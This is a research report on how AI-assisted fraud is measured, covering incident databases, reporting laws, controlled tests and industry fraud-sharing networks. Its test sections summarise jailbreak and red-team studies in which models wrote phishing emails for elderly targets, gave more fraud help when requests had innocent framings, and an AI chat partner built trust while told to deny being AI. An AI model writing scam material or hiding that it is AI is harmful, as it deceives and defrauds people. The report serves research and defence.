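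The FTC cites research that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles consumer complaints. Allowing for underreporting, the FTC estimates that fraud could have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times the reported losses. Surveys can reach people who never complained. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), for example, covers how often people experience APP fraud and how they report it. But surveys can't capture details that respondents never knew. Someone who took a call from a supposed grandson in trouble may remember that the caller sounded like him, but not know whether the voice was cloned or was a person doing a good impression on a bad line.

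### How scans of training data inflated a count

One company's reports can also distort an official count, as happened with child sexual abuse material in 2025. US law requires online companies to report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) when they become aware of it. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services.

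Before training its models on images and videos from the public web, Amazon compared them with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, then removed and reported the matches. It deliberately set a loose threshold so that the software would flag even doubtful matches. When people at Amazon later reviewed the 1,098,047 reports, they confirmed abuse material in only 4,376. The other 99.60% were false positives. In April 2026, Amazon told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that it had retracted these and that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material (Amazon, 2026).

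The reports counted as AI-related because NCMEC's form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that companies ticked it for different reasons. Some had found images made with AI, while others had received a prompt asking for one or had found old material in training data. In July 2025 the *New York Times*, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet, reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them. A press release for a Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated abuse images were spreading, and the misunderstanding lasted until Bloomberg investigated in January 2026.

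NCMEC could not easily have corrected the error from the reports alone, because they did not include the file or its digital fingerprint. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), the head of NCMEC's reporting service said Amazon had given "very little to almost no information" about where the material came from. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn it had learned of the false positives only in January. It also said it was planning a more detailed form, but that any form would depend on what companies chose to enter.

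Without Amazon's reports, the total for 2025 is still around 400,000, about six times the total for 2024. It is less clear how much of this is new AI-generated material. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate such material. In NCMEC's breakdown, about 145,000 of those involved users who had AI "engage or alter" an existing abuse file, with no text prompt in the report. About 30,000 involved attempts to generate material with an uploaded file and a prompt, and just over 7,000 involved users who had generated or possessed it. Another 133,000 reports had too little information to show what part AI had played.

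Pfefferkorn wrote in January 2026, before NCMEC published the breakdown, that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. The 7,000 reports are consistent with that view, but the 145,000 are harder to judge because altering an existing image can also create new abuse material.

Companies also labeled far too few files as AI-generated, even though the reporting system produced far too many AI-related reports. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had marked only about 11,000 files that way. A shared fraud database with one box for AI could also overcount some uses of AI and miss others. Separate fields could record whether the offender used AI to write messages, used it to imitate a voice or only mentioned it as a selling point, and who confirmed this.

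### Incident databases built from news

Public databases of AI incidents avoid part of the labeling problem by collecting only events that seem to involve AI. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined all three, removed duplicates and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, ranging from car crashes to biased software. The FBI received more than twice that number of AI-related complaints in 2025 alone.

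The databases are small partly because they rely on the news. The OECD's monitor groups news articles about the same event, and the AI Incident Database also draws on press reports. They are likely to include a faked video call that costs a company millions, but not a scammer who has a chatbot translate 200 text messages. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that such databases favor sudden, dramatic events that the press reports in English. They tend to miss slow or widespread harm.

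Mengesha and colleagues also explain why a rising number of entries does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous. A count combines three things: how likely an incident is to be reported, how much people use the AI system, and how often its use leads to harm. In simplified form:

recorded incidents = share reported × amount of use × harm per use

If journalists become three times as likely to cover voice-cloning scams, the number of recorded incidents triples even if the scams are no more common. If twice as many people use a chatbot, the number of incidents involving it doubles even if each conversation is as safe as before.

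The method is to estimate harm and use separately for two periods and compare the trends. The analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period, then looks for a direct measurement. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources, treating the databases as a lower bound. If those are lacking too, the analyst asks experts for a range. When the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst must not give an estimate.

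The number of entries in an incident database can be a poor measure of how much harm occurred, as a worked example on chatbots and self-harm shows. Researchers used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. It found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Those entries represented two harmful conversations in 2024 and somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Most of the 2025 entries described one person or a safety test, but three were broader accounts, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users. A single disclosure from a developer can therefore add more conversations to the total than all the individual cases in the database combined.

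Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating exposure to voice-cloning fraud by combining census data on age with surveys of how many people encounter scams. The harm would be harder to estimate, because no source reliably separates calls with cloned voices from other calls. For scam messages written by chatbots, giving no estimate may be the most defensible option at present.

### What companies disclose to investors

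Company filings could fill some of the gaps, since US securities law requires listed companies to describe their material risks. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether they do by comparing the incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. They used a language model to sort the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into 24 types of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, the model's labels closely matched a human coder's.

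For 1,901 incidents, company filings were available from both before and after the event. In half of these (950), the company had not disclosed that type of risk at either time. In 845 it had disclosed the risk both before and after, in 99 only afterwards, and in seven only beforehand. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Disclosure rates were 67% for system failures and 2% for harm to society, such as damage to the information ecosystem.

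The result depends partly on how finely the researchers sorted the risks. The share that companies never disclosed falls to 42% with seven broad categories, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts. Even the successful matches contain little information about the incident. Almost half of the valid ones rely on a general sentence about the company's AI, so one standard warning about misuse could match any number of scams. That may be enough for investors, but the filings would add hardly any facts to a shared incident corpus.

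The study also has limits that matter for fraud. It leaves out privately held developers because they file no such reports. It does not treat a person who uses AI privately as a deployer, so a lone scammer's chatbot use would enter only through the company that provided the chatbot. Allmendinger and colleagues cite separate research that compared recorded incidents with model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, and found that developers and researchers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation.

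### What the law requires AI companies to report

Laws that make companies report AI incidents could produce better records than news reports do, but so far they cover little ordinary fraud. Mengesha and colleagues describe two sets of reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act. Article 73 requires companies that provide or deploy "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

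Article 55 is more relevant to scams, because offenders mostly use general-purpose chatbots. The act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. A very large fraud might count as serious harm to property, but the $24,000 loss in the invented case probably would not. Mengesha and colleagues consider the definition too narrow to cover many harms that most people would call serious.

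California's SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones. They must report security breaches, loss of control over a model and catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law covers theft by deception only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Marsh's operator pasted in every message by hand, so the scam would not meet this condition however large its losses. New York's RAISE Act has a similarly narrow scope and does not take effect until 2027.

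As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues had found no other jurisdiction that required companies to report AI incidents. None of the three laws requires the reports to be public, and the EU's act also does not provide for combining reports sent to national authorities with those sent to the AI Office.

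## What controlled tests show about AI help with fraud

Records of real fraud rarely show how much AI contributed, so researchers also run controlled tests, using three main designs. A compliance test checks whether a model carries out a harmful request or refuses. A usefulness test grades how much the model's answers would help an offender. In a human trial, volunteers receive AI-written messages or AI-voiced calls, and researchers record how they respond.

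In the most detailed test so far of how useful AI is for fraud, most answers gave little practical help. In human trials, AI has persuaded people about as well as human writers and callers, and sometimes better. These findings are compatible because a message can deceive someone even if an offender could have written it without AI.

### Compliance tests

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested whether six models would write scam messages aimed at older people. They sent each model 40 requests, ten in each of four styles. Some requests stated a criminal purpose, some gave a cover story and some did not mention crime. Another AI model judged whether each answer contained a scam message. An answer with a disclaimer still counted as compliance.

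Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 complied least often. The other four models, from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, each complied with at least seven of the ten requests in at least one style. With so few requests, the test ranks the models only roughly. It may also understate how much help an offender could get, since offenders can reword a request, try again or switch models.

Compliance tests are cheap, and researchers can repeat them whenever a developer releases a new model. They show whether safeguards stop the requests in the test, but not how useful the answers would be for fraud, because a clumsy scam email and a convincing one both count as compliance.

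Heiding and Lermen therefore sent model-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California, who had agreed to join a study on emails. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link. Meta's model wrote 91 of the 268 emails and got eight of the clicks, while DeepSeek's wrote 40 and got none. These numbers are too small to show which model writes better scams, since DeepSeek's true rate could still be about 9%, the same as Meta's. The trial also included no emails written by people, so it does not show whether AI made the volunteers more likely to click.

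### The UK framework for multi-step fraud

An offender planning a fraud may ask a chatbot for help many times, so one refusal or one answer doesn't show how much it would help overall. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, February 2026) measured how useful models were over a series of 12 requests. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

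They first read developers' documents, research papers and reports on consumer trends to find which abilities might help offenders, and settled on advanced reasoning and web search. They then divided fraud into six stages: planning, researching the target, creating false identities or documents, deceiving the target, avoiding detection and reaching more targets. They based these stages on Britain's fraud law and an analysis of past incidents.

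Incident databases helped the researchers decide which features of a fraud to vary, such as how long the offender stays in contact with the victim. Figures from a bank, a fraud prevention body and the police helped them choose three common types: romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft. Law enforcement and policy experts reviewed the stages, the scenarios and the wording of the requests. The incident reports were less helpful on AI itself, because they rarely named the model an offender used or described how existing defenses performed.

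Each scenario had three versions: one for a lone offender without technical skills, one for a lone offender with them, and one for an organized group. The researchers wrote two requests for each of the six stages. They wrote each request twice, once with an openly criminal purpose and once with an innocent-sounding one, for a total of 216 prompts. The prompts did not change in response to a model's answers. This made it easier to compare models, but a real offender could follow up on whatever the model offered.

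The researchers tested 14 models: five Claude models from Anthropic, two models from OpenAI, two from xAI, three from the French company Mistral, and two "uncensored" open-weight models. The uncensored models were a Mistral model and a Llama model trained further to remove their safeguards. With different settings for reasoning and safeguards, the study covered 20,088 combinations of model and prompt, and the researchers ran each one five times. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much more capable models.

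Each answer received a score from 1 to 6 on two scales. Actionability measures how ready the material is for use in a fraud, and information access measures how far the answer goes beyond what a web search would find.

| Score | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal or no answer | Refusal or no answer |
| 2 | Generic information | Similar to a basic web search |
| 3 | Tailored drafts that need more work | Better organized than a person's own research |
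| 4 | Material ready for use | Detailed guidance, including how to solve problems |
| 5 | A tool that works with human oversight | New insights and details that are hard to find |
| 6 | A tool that needs little human direction | Predictions of future developments |

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, did the grading. It agreed with human experts on information access about as well as they agreed with each other. It agreed with them less well on actionability, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.85 among the experts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some of the high scores may therefore be grading errors.

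On actionability, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or higher. On information access, 67.5% scored 1 or 2, and 7.5% scored 4 or higher. Mai and colleagues conclude that the models provided "relatively minimal uplift" unless an offender made extensive efforts to get around the safeguards.

The actionability scores support that conclusion better than the information scores do. By subtraction, 25% of answers scored exactly 3 on information access, which means the grader judged them more efficient than manual research. An offender could save time with such answers even if they contained nothing new. The researchers also had experts judge what a web search would have found instead of running searches, so the test measures uplift only approximately.

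A low score can also reflect either a refusal or a poor answer. The uncensored models help separate the two because they rarely refuse. Of their answers, 22.5% scored 4 or higher on actionability. But both models are small, with 8 billion and 24 billion parameters, so the result may understate what a leading model could provide without safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, states that the high-scoring answers came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. The paper's figures do not seem to fit this. If the two uncensored models went through the same tests as every other configuration, they produced about 6% of all answers. With 22.5% of their answers scoring 4 or higher on actionability, they would account for only about a quarter of all the answers that scored that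 high. The institute may also be counting Mistral's ordinary open-weight models, but those would have needed very high scores to make up the difference.

The choice of model affected actionability more than anything else the researchers varied. When requests had an innocent-sounding purpose, average actionability scores ranged from 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.26 for the uncensored Llama model. Larger or newer models did not consistently give more help. But among models that reason before answering, longer reasoning was associated with more helpful answers.

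Models also gave more help when a request's stated purpose sounded innocent, by an average of 0.86 points on actionability and 1.20 on information access. The difference was largest for identity theft, where the requests were more technical. Models almost always refused identity theft requests when the purpose was openly criminal. The simulated offender's technical skill made little difference. Adding simple instructions meant to disable the safeguards also made little difference, though the researchers expect more sophisticated attempts to work better.

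The framework covers text only, so its results do not apply to cloned voices or fake video. It also focuses on plans and specialist information, so it is less suited to measuring help with translation, a common request in OpenAI's scam cases.

### Trials of emails, conversations and calls

In human trials, people respond to a message directly, so researchers don't have to guess how useful it would be. But trials vary a lot in which response they measure. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 participants rated AI-written phishing emails as less suspicious than real ones. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people what they would do with simulated phishing messages, and warns that choosing to open a link in a survey is different from clicking one. Other trials recorded what people did, though none of those described here took money from anyone.

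*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial that directly compared AI-written phishing emails with emails written by human experts. The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25. The click rate was 54% for AI-written emails, 54% for the experts' emails, 56% for AI-written emails that a person had checked or edited, and 12% for an ordinary spam email.

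There may be a real difference between AI and human experts despite their equal rates, because in groups of 25 each person changes the rate by four percentage points. The AI system also searched for information on each participant and wrote them a personal email, while the human experts wrote one email for their whole group. The experts might have done better if they had researched each person, but that would have taken much longer.

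*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied longer conversations like those in romance scams. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, one human and one AI. The researchers had told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online, but not that one partner was an AI. Both partners tried to build trust using methods from real scammers' playbooks, although the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for a fake investment platform.

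Ten of the 22 participants (46%) agreed when the AI partner recommended an app, compared with four (18%) when the human did. The two partners recommended different apps for different reasons, which may explain part of the gap. Participants also reported more trust in the AI and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

The human partners were also weaker than those a real scam center might use. They were recruited from a university, had six hours of training, and chatted as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and that many are desperate because they are doing forced labor. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI can maintain a trusting relationship for a week, but weaker evidence that it would outperform an experienced scammer.

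The largest of these studies, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 4,100 US adults about scam phone calls. Each participant heard a recording or read a transcript of one call, made with one of six AI voice systems or by a person, and rated whether they would do what the caller asked. Across the five types of scam, 16.5% said they would or might comply with the AI caller.

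The highest compliance rate, 36%, was for a cloned voice that posed as the listener's sister in distress. That figure includes people who said they were unsure, and agreeing in a survey carries no risk. But the voice was presumably not cloned from the listener's own sister, and a clone of her voice might be more convincing. The team's summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, reports that a human caller asking for a donation reached 32.6%, so the story may matter as much as the voice. How persuasive listeners found the caller predicted compliance better than whether the caller sounded human.

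Listeners were also poor at telling AI voices from human ones. They labeled AI voices correctly about 70% of the time but human voices at most 46% of the time, so they seem to have suspected most callers of being AI. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people judged 16 scam-style recordings, half of them human, and were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. An incident record would therefore need more evidence of voice cloning than the victim's report.

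### What developers and governments test

Developers publish far more about biological and cyber tests than about fraud tests. They report the results in system cards released with each model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 devotes about 16 pages to chemical and biological tests, about 14 to cybersecurity and about five to general tests of harmful requests. Child safety, mental health and elections have their own headings in the table of contents, but fraud does not.

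In the general tests, the model avoided facilitating harm in 94.67% of single requests. On Anthropic's consumer site, where the model receives extra safety instructions, the rate was 99.53%. Both figures combine 16 policy areas. If fraud is one of them and each area counts equally, a drop of 16 percentage points on fraud requests would lower the overall rate by only one point.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra acts more safely than the previous model when a user asks it to carry out tasks that would help commit fraud. However, the fixed set of prompts that OpenAI uses to test resistance to jailbreaks covers biology, violence and cybersecurity.

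This emphasis partly reflects the companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic's, for instance, is designed for catastrophic risks, which are far more serious than a single scam. Cyberattacks are also easier to test. Anthropic can have an AI attacker try to break into an isolated computer system and use software to check whether it succeeded. One outside firm spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to help with attacks on software.

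Success at fraud is harder to check because it depends on how a person reacts. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested whether a version of the model without safeguards could run a political influence campaign. The model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the model's targets were simulated people.

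The UK AI Security Institute tests fraud more directly. Its *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes work on tests that go beyond text and plans to test consumer apps built on AI models, such as apps that generate or edit content. Staff also analyze anonymized usage data for signs of misuse. In June 2026 the institute released RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, in text and speech and in five languages. This is relevant to romance scams because the AI partner in the trial by Gressel and colleagues was instructed to deny being AI.

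### What the three designs leave out

Each design measures one part of a fraud and leaves out much of what determines whether an offender gets paid.

| | Compliance test | Usefulness test | Human trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can show | Whether safeguards stop the tested requests | How good the answers are by experts' standards | How people respond to AI |
| Real offenders | Researchers play the offender | Researchers play the offender, with advice from experts | Researchers, staff or AI play the offender |
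| Offenders' alternatives | Not measured | Experts' estimate of what a web search would find | Human writers or callers, in some trials |
| Platform defenses | Usually left out | Usually left out | Usually left out |
| Payment controls | Left out | Left out | Left out, because the trial ends before payment |
| Scale | Not measured | Covers requests for advice on scaling, not the results | Researchers fix the number of targets |

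Whether AI makes fraud cheaper can depend on what it is compared with. In the voice study, the team estimated that human callers on US wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the six AI systems would make a profit of about $1 to $3. But scam centers do not pay US wages. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with such centers, and heard that trafficked workers still cost less than paying for AI through a developer's programming interface. AI could therefore save money for a lone offender in the United States but raise costs for a gang in Myanmar.

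Researchers often have to remove the defenses that real offenders face. In the 2024 email trial, several email services blocked the ordinary spam message, so the team rewrote it until every service they tested let it through. The trial could therefore measure how people reacted to the emails, but not how many would have reached an inbox. Tests of the models usually leave out the account monitoring that might lead a developer to ban an offender halfway through a scam.

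Payment controls can also stop a fraud after the victim has been deceived. One volunteer who clicked in the trial with older people, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

The number of people a gang can contact could matter more than how persuasive its messages are. Suppose a gang contacts 1,000 people a month without AI and 2% of them pay, which makes 20 victims. With AI, it contacts 5,000 people a month and only 1.5% pay. In a trial comparing the two sets of messages, the AI version would appear less effective, but the gang would now have 75 victims a month. If platforms then noticed the extra activity and blocked four out of five messages, the number of victims would fall to 15.

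## Information sharing within one industry

Volunteers in controlled tests do not lose money, so evidence about real losses has to come from the companies that handled the fraud. Many of these companies already share data with others in their industry, including competitors. Banks warn each other about hackers and dishonest customers, phone companies work together to trace illegal calls, and AI developers tell each other how users get around their safeguards. The banks' and phone companies' arrangements help stop fraud but seem to collect little information about how offenders use AI. The AI developers' main arrangement covers much larger dangers and leaves out ordinary fraud.

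### How FS-ISAC works

US financial firms founded the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) in 1999, after a presidential directive encouraged critical industries to form such centers. It is a nonprofit that firms pay to join. It checks that each applicant belongs to the industry, because an offender who got in could read what banks know about current attacks.

Suppose criminals send a bank's staff emails that install malicious software. The bank can report the sender's address, the web domain and the software's digital fingerprint to FS-ISAC, which passes these details to other members as a warning. A second bank can then search its systems for them and block them, possibly before anyone there opens one of the malicious emails.

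Members control who may see a warning by attaching a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of handling rules common in computer security. Red limits the information to the people who receive it directly. Amber lets recipients share it within their organization and with clients who need it to protect themselves, and a stricter form of amber excludes the clients. Green allows sharing across the security community but not publication, and clear allows publication.

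The labels make firms more willing to share, but they can also keep useful information inside the industry. In the invented case, the woman's bank might share the address of the fake trading site under an amber label. Other banks could then block the site and warn their customers, but they could not tell the social platform that ran the advertisement unless the first bank agreed.

Software can process warnings automatically only if members write them in the same format. FS-ISAC therefore supports STIX, a standard format for describing threats, and TAXII, a standard way to send those descriptions. STIX has detailed fields for an indicator such as a web domain, including the period for which it is valid. For an incident, the current version offers little more than a name and a free-text description, with no standard field for the victim's loss. Firms can add their own fields, but these help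 in pooling data only if other firms adopt them too.

Members can also submit a report without revealing their name to other members, which matters to a bank that does not want competitors to learn of an attack. Anonymity does little harm when reports are used for blocking, since a malicious domain is equally dangerous whoever reports it. It is a bigger problem for measurement, because if the woman's bank and the mule's bank both reported the invented scam anonymously, a researcher might count the incident and the $24,000 twice.

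FS-ISAC's members also exchange information on fraud, but the center focuses mainly on attacks on financial firms and their systems. In the invented case, the woman logged in to her own account and sent the money herself, so nobody attacked a bank's systems.

### What a firm must prove to a fraud consortium

A fraud consortium is more likely to hold a record of such a case, because it collects data on suspicious customers and accounts. Cifas, a British nonprofit founded in 1988, runs the National Fraud Database. Many of its members are banks and lenders, but insurers, telecom companies and public bodies also belong, so it already extends beyond one industry. Members search the database and add to it. If a bank finds an earlier record about an applicant for an account, it is supposed to investigate further, not reject the application automatically.

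A record can last for six years and make it hard for a person to get a bank account, so Cifas requires more than suspicion. Before a member files, it must meet four conditions:

- It has reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime.
- Its evidence is clear, relevant and rigorous enough that it could confidently report the person to the police.
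- The conduct fits one of the types of case that Cifas defines.
- It has refused or withdrawn a product because of the fraud, unless it was obliged to provide the product or the person had already received the full benefit.

The Financial Ombudsman Service, which hears complaints about these records, looks for strong evidence that the holder of a mule account knew the money was, or might be, illegitimate. Proof that stolen money arrived is not enough. If the holder in the invented case did not fully understand the arrangement, the bank might close the account but lack the evidence to file a record.

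This protects people from unfair records, but it makes the database a poor source for counting. Suppose banks close 1,000 accounts that received stolen money and can prove that 600 of the holders were dishonest. The database would rightly omit the other 400 people, and anyone using it to count mule accounts would miss 40% of them. It would also have no record of the offender who played "Daniel Marsh", because that person was never a customer of either bank.

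Seven large US banks own Early Warning Services, which runs the payment network Zelle and databases that banks use to check customers and accounts. The Aspen Institute, a policy research organization, describes two of the company's services in *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence*, a study of US information exchanges. One, which began in 2018, notifies a bank when its customer receives a Zelle payment that someone has reported as fraud or a scam. The other, which began in 2021, gives banks a real-time fraud score for a payment.

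A Zelle notification starts with a report, so a bank can receive it before anyone has proved fraud. Stricter rules apply when banks use Early Warning Services' data to decide whether to open an account, because the company is then a consumer reporting agency, like a credit bureau, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A bank must not supply information that it knows or has reasonable cause to believe is inaccurate. Customers can dispute a record, and the company usually has 30 days to investigate. Unlike Cifas's rules, the act does not specify what evidence a bank needs before it calls something fraud.

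An alert can reasonably require less proof than a lasting record, because a mistaken alert usually only delays a payment. But a researcher could not treat an alert or a high score as proof that a payment was fraudulent.

Banks may not fully use a consortium even if they own it. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, sued Early Warning Services and three of its owners. The bureau alleged, among other things, that banks had not told others on the Zelle network about known fraudulent transactions. It dropped the case in March 2025, so no court ruled on the allegation.

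### How phone companies trace an illegal call

Phone companies go further than sharing alerts and scores: they trace the path of individual calls. The Industry Traceback Group, led by the trade association USTelecom, has done this since 2015 and is the official traceback consortium under the TRACED Act, a US federal law against illegal automated calls. Tracing is necessary because callers can fake the number that appears on a victim's phone. The route is harder to hide because each company that carries a call records which company passed it on.

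Suppose a man in Ohio receives a call from someone posing as his bank. The group gives his phone company the time of the call and the two numbers, and asks where the call came from. The company names a second carrier, the second names a third, and the third finds that it brought the call into the country for a customer abroad. The trace ends when a company identifies the account that made the call, or when the next company does not answer. Federal rules require US phone companies to respond within 24 hours, so they are less free to ignore a request than members of a voluntary exchange.

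Each phone company answers a question about only one call, so none has to open its full call records to competitors. Together, the answers still combine several companies' data about a single event, as a shared incident corpus would need to do. Tracing a whole scam would be harder, because the companies involved rarely have a detail in common that is as useful as the time and numbers of a call.

Phone records do not include the conversation, but a traceback can still help investigate misuse of AI when someone has recorded the call. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. According to the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecom regulator, the group helped trace the calls to Lingo Telecom, the company that had put them on the network. A political consultant admitted he was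 behind the calls.

Since 2022, CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, has run a clearinghouse where messaging companies and government agencies share information about suspected spam and scam texts. The clearinghouse might have helped in the invented case if the woman had reported the text.

### The Aspen Institute's study of 12 exchanges

The Aspen Institute compared 12 private-sector exchanges operating in the United States in November 2025, including those of FS-ISAC, Early Warning Services, the traceback group and CTIA. Members of a national task force on scams suggested exchanges to approach. The researchers interviewed the providers of six and collected written surveys from the other six. They excluded government exchanges and platforms outside the United States, so the comparison does not cover Cifas.

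The 12 exchanges in the study chose to respond, and the providers assessed their own services. Zelle and Plaid, a financial data company, helped fund the task force and the study, and three of the 12 services belong to Plaid or to Zelle's operator. The study is therefore a better guide to what exchanges offer than to how well they perform.

It identifies six types of service, most of which could have been useful at some point in the invented scam:

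| Service | What members get | Possible use in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Direct database access | Detailed data that members analyze themselves | A bank searches for other payments to the mule's account |
| Member-to-member sharing | A private channel between two or more members | The two banks discuss the account |
| Signal quality evaluation | Checks on the accuracy of what members submit | Staff confirm that the trading site is fake before others block it |
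| Trend analysis | Reports or live data on current scams | Banks learn that false investment advisers are becoming more common |
| Case bundling for law enforcement | Evidence packaged for the police | Investigators receive several victims' cases together |
| Proactive alerts | Warnings about a risky account, person or pattern | The woman's bank questions her next transfer |

Only four of the 12 exchanges span several industries. They are Meta's exchange, the Global Signal Exchange, the National Cyber-Forensics and Training Alliance (which works against cybercrime) and the National Elder Fraud Coordination Center (which prepares cases about fraud against older people). Of the other eight, five serve finance, including one for cryptocurrency, two serve communications and one serves companies that manage web domains. No exchange has all the data needed to follow a scam from beginning to end.

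Most of the data types the study lists are signals: domains and internet addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, financial account numbers and cryptocurrency addresses. The other two are transaction details and identity verification. Transaction details could show what a victim lost, but none of the categories covers how the offender deceived the victim or whether AI was involved. Some information exchanges may hold this information in written reports, but a researcher would have to extract it before comparing cases.

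Membership also overstates how much companies share. Interviewees said some firms sign the agreements, often pay a fee, and then neither contribute data nor answer requests. The study links this partly to legal and regulatory concerns, but does not count the inactive firms. An exchange could therefore list most of the country's large banks as members and still receive most of its data from a few of them.

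The exchanges have no common way to measure whether they reduce fraud. The Aspen Institute suggests starting with three counts (fraudulent accounts taken down, referrals to the police and scammers blocked) and the speed of takedowns. The counts could rise simply because scammers opened more accounts. Speed is more informative, but a fast takedown achieves little if the offender opens a new account an hour later. A better test would compare losses at similar firms that joined an exchange at different times, but the firms would have to disclose those losses in a consistent form.

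### The AI developers' agreement

AI developers have their own exchange through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek, whose models featured in the fraud tests, are not on the list.

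The agreement covers three categories, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out with examples. A scam like the invented one would hardly fit any of them:

| Category | Examples | Would the "Marsh" scam fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards); tampering with training data | Only if the offender used a jailbreak, and then mainly the jailbreak itself |
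| Threats | People or methods that could give someone unauthorized access to a model or control over it | No, because the offender used an ordinary account |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; models acting on their own | No, because the model only wrote posts and messages |

The agreement leaves out fraud by design. The forum limits sharing to serious risks to national security and public safety, especially weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks. It focuses on abilities that could cause large-scale harm, and its examples do not include writing a convincing adviser's biography. Fraud losses run to billions of dollars a year, but they come from many separate crimes.

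The forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that in the first year members shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that are "dual-use", meaning they can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The update gives no count of the items shared or the resulting fixes, so its claim that sharing made models safer is hard to check.

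The test data are still relevant to fraud, because scammers' translation requests are also dual-use. The agreement also lets members use what they receive to improve safety evaluations, monitoring and safeguards, provided the purpose is safety or security. Developers therefore already have legal and technical arrangements for turning one company's findings into tests that others can run. They would have to widen the agreement or sign another to do the same for fraud.

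The May brief defends the narrow scope by arguing that a clear focus brings together the teams who can act on the information, while a vague mandate produces "low-value noise". This is a reasonable argument against sending every scam report to biosecurity researchers, but a weaker one against sharing fraud data at all, because the developers' fraud investigators could have a separate channel with its own rules.

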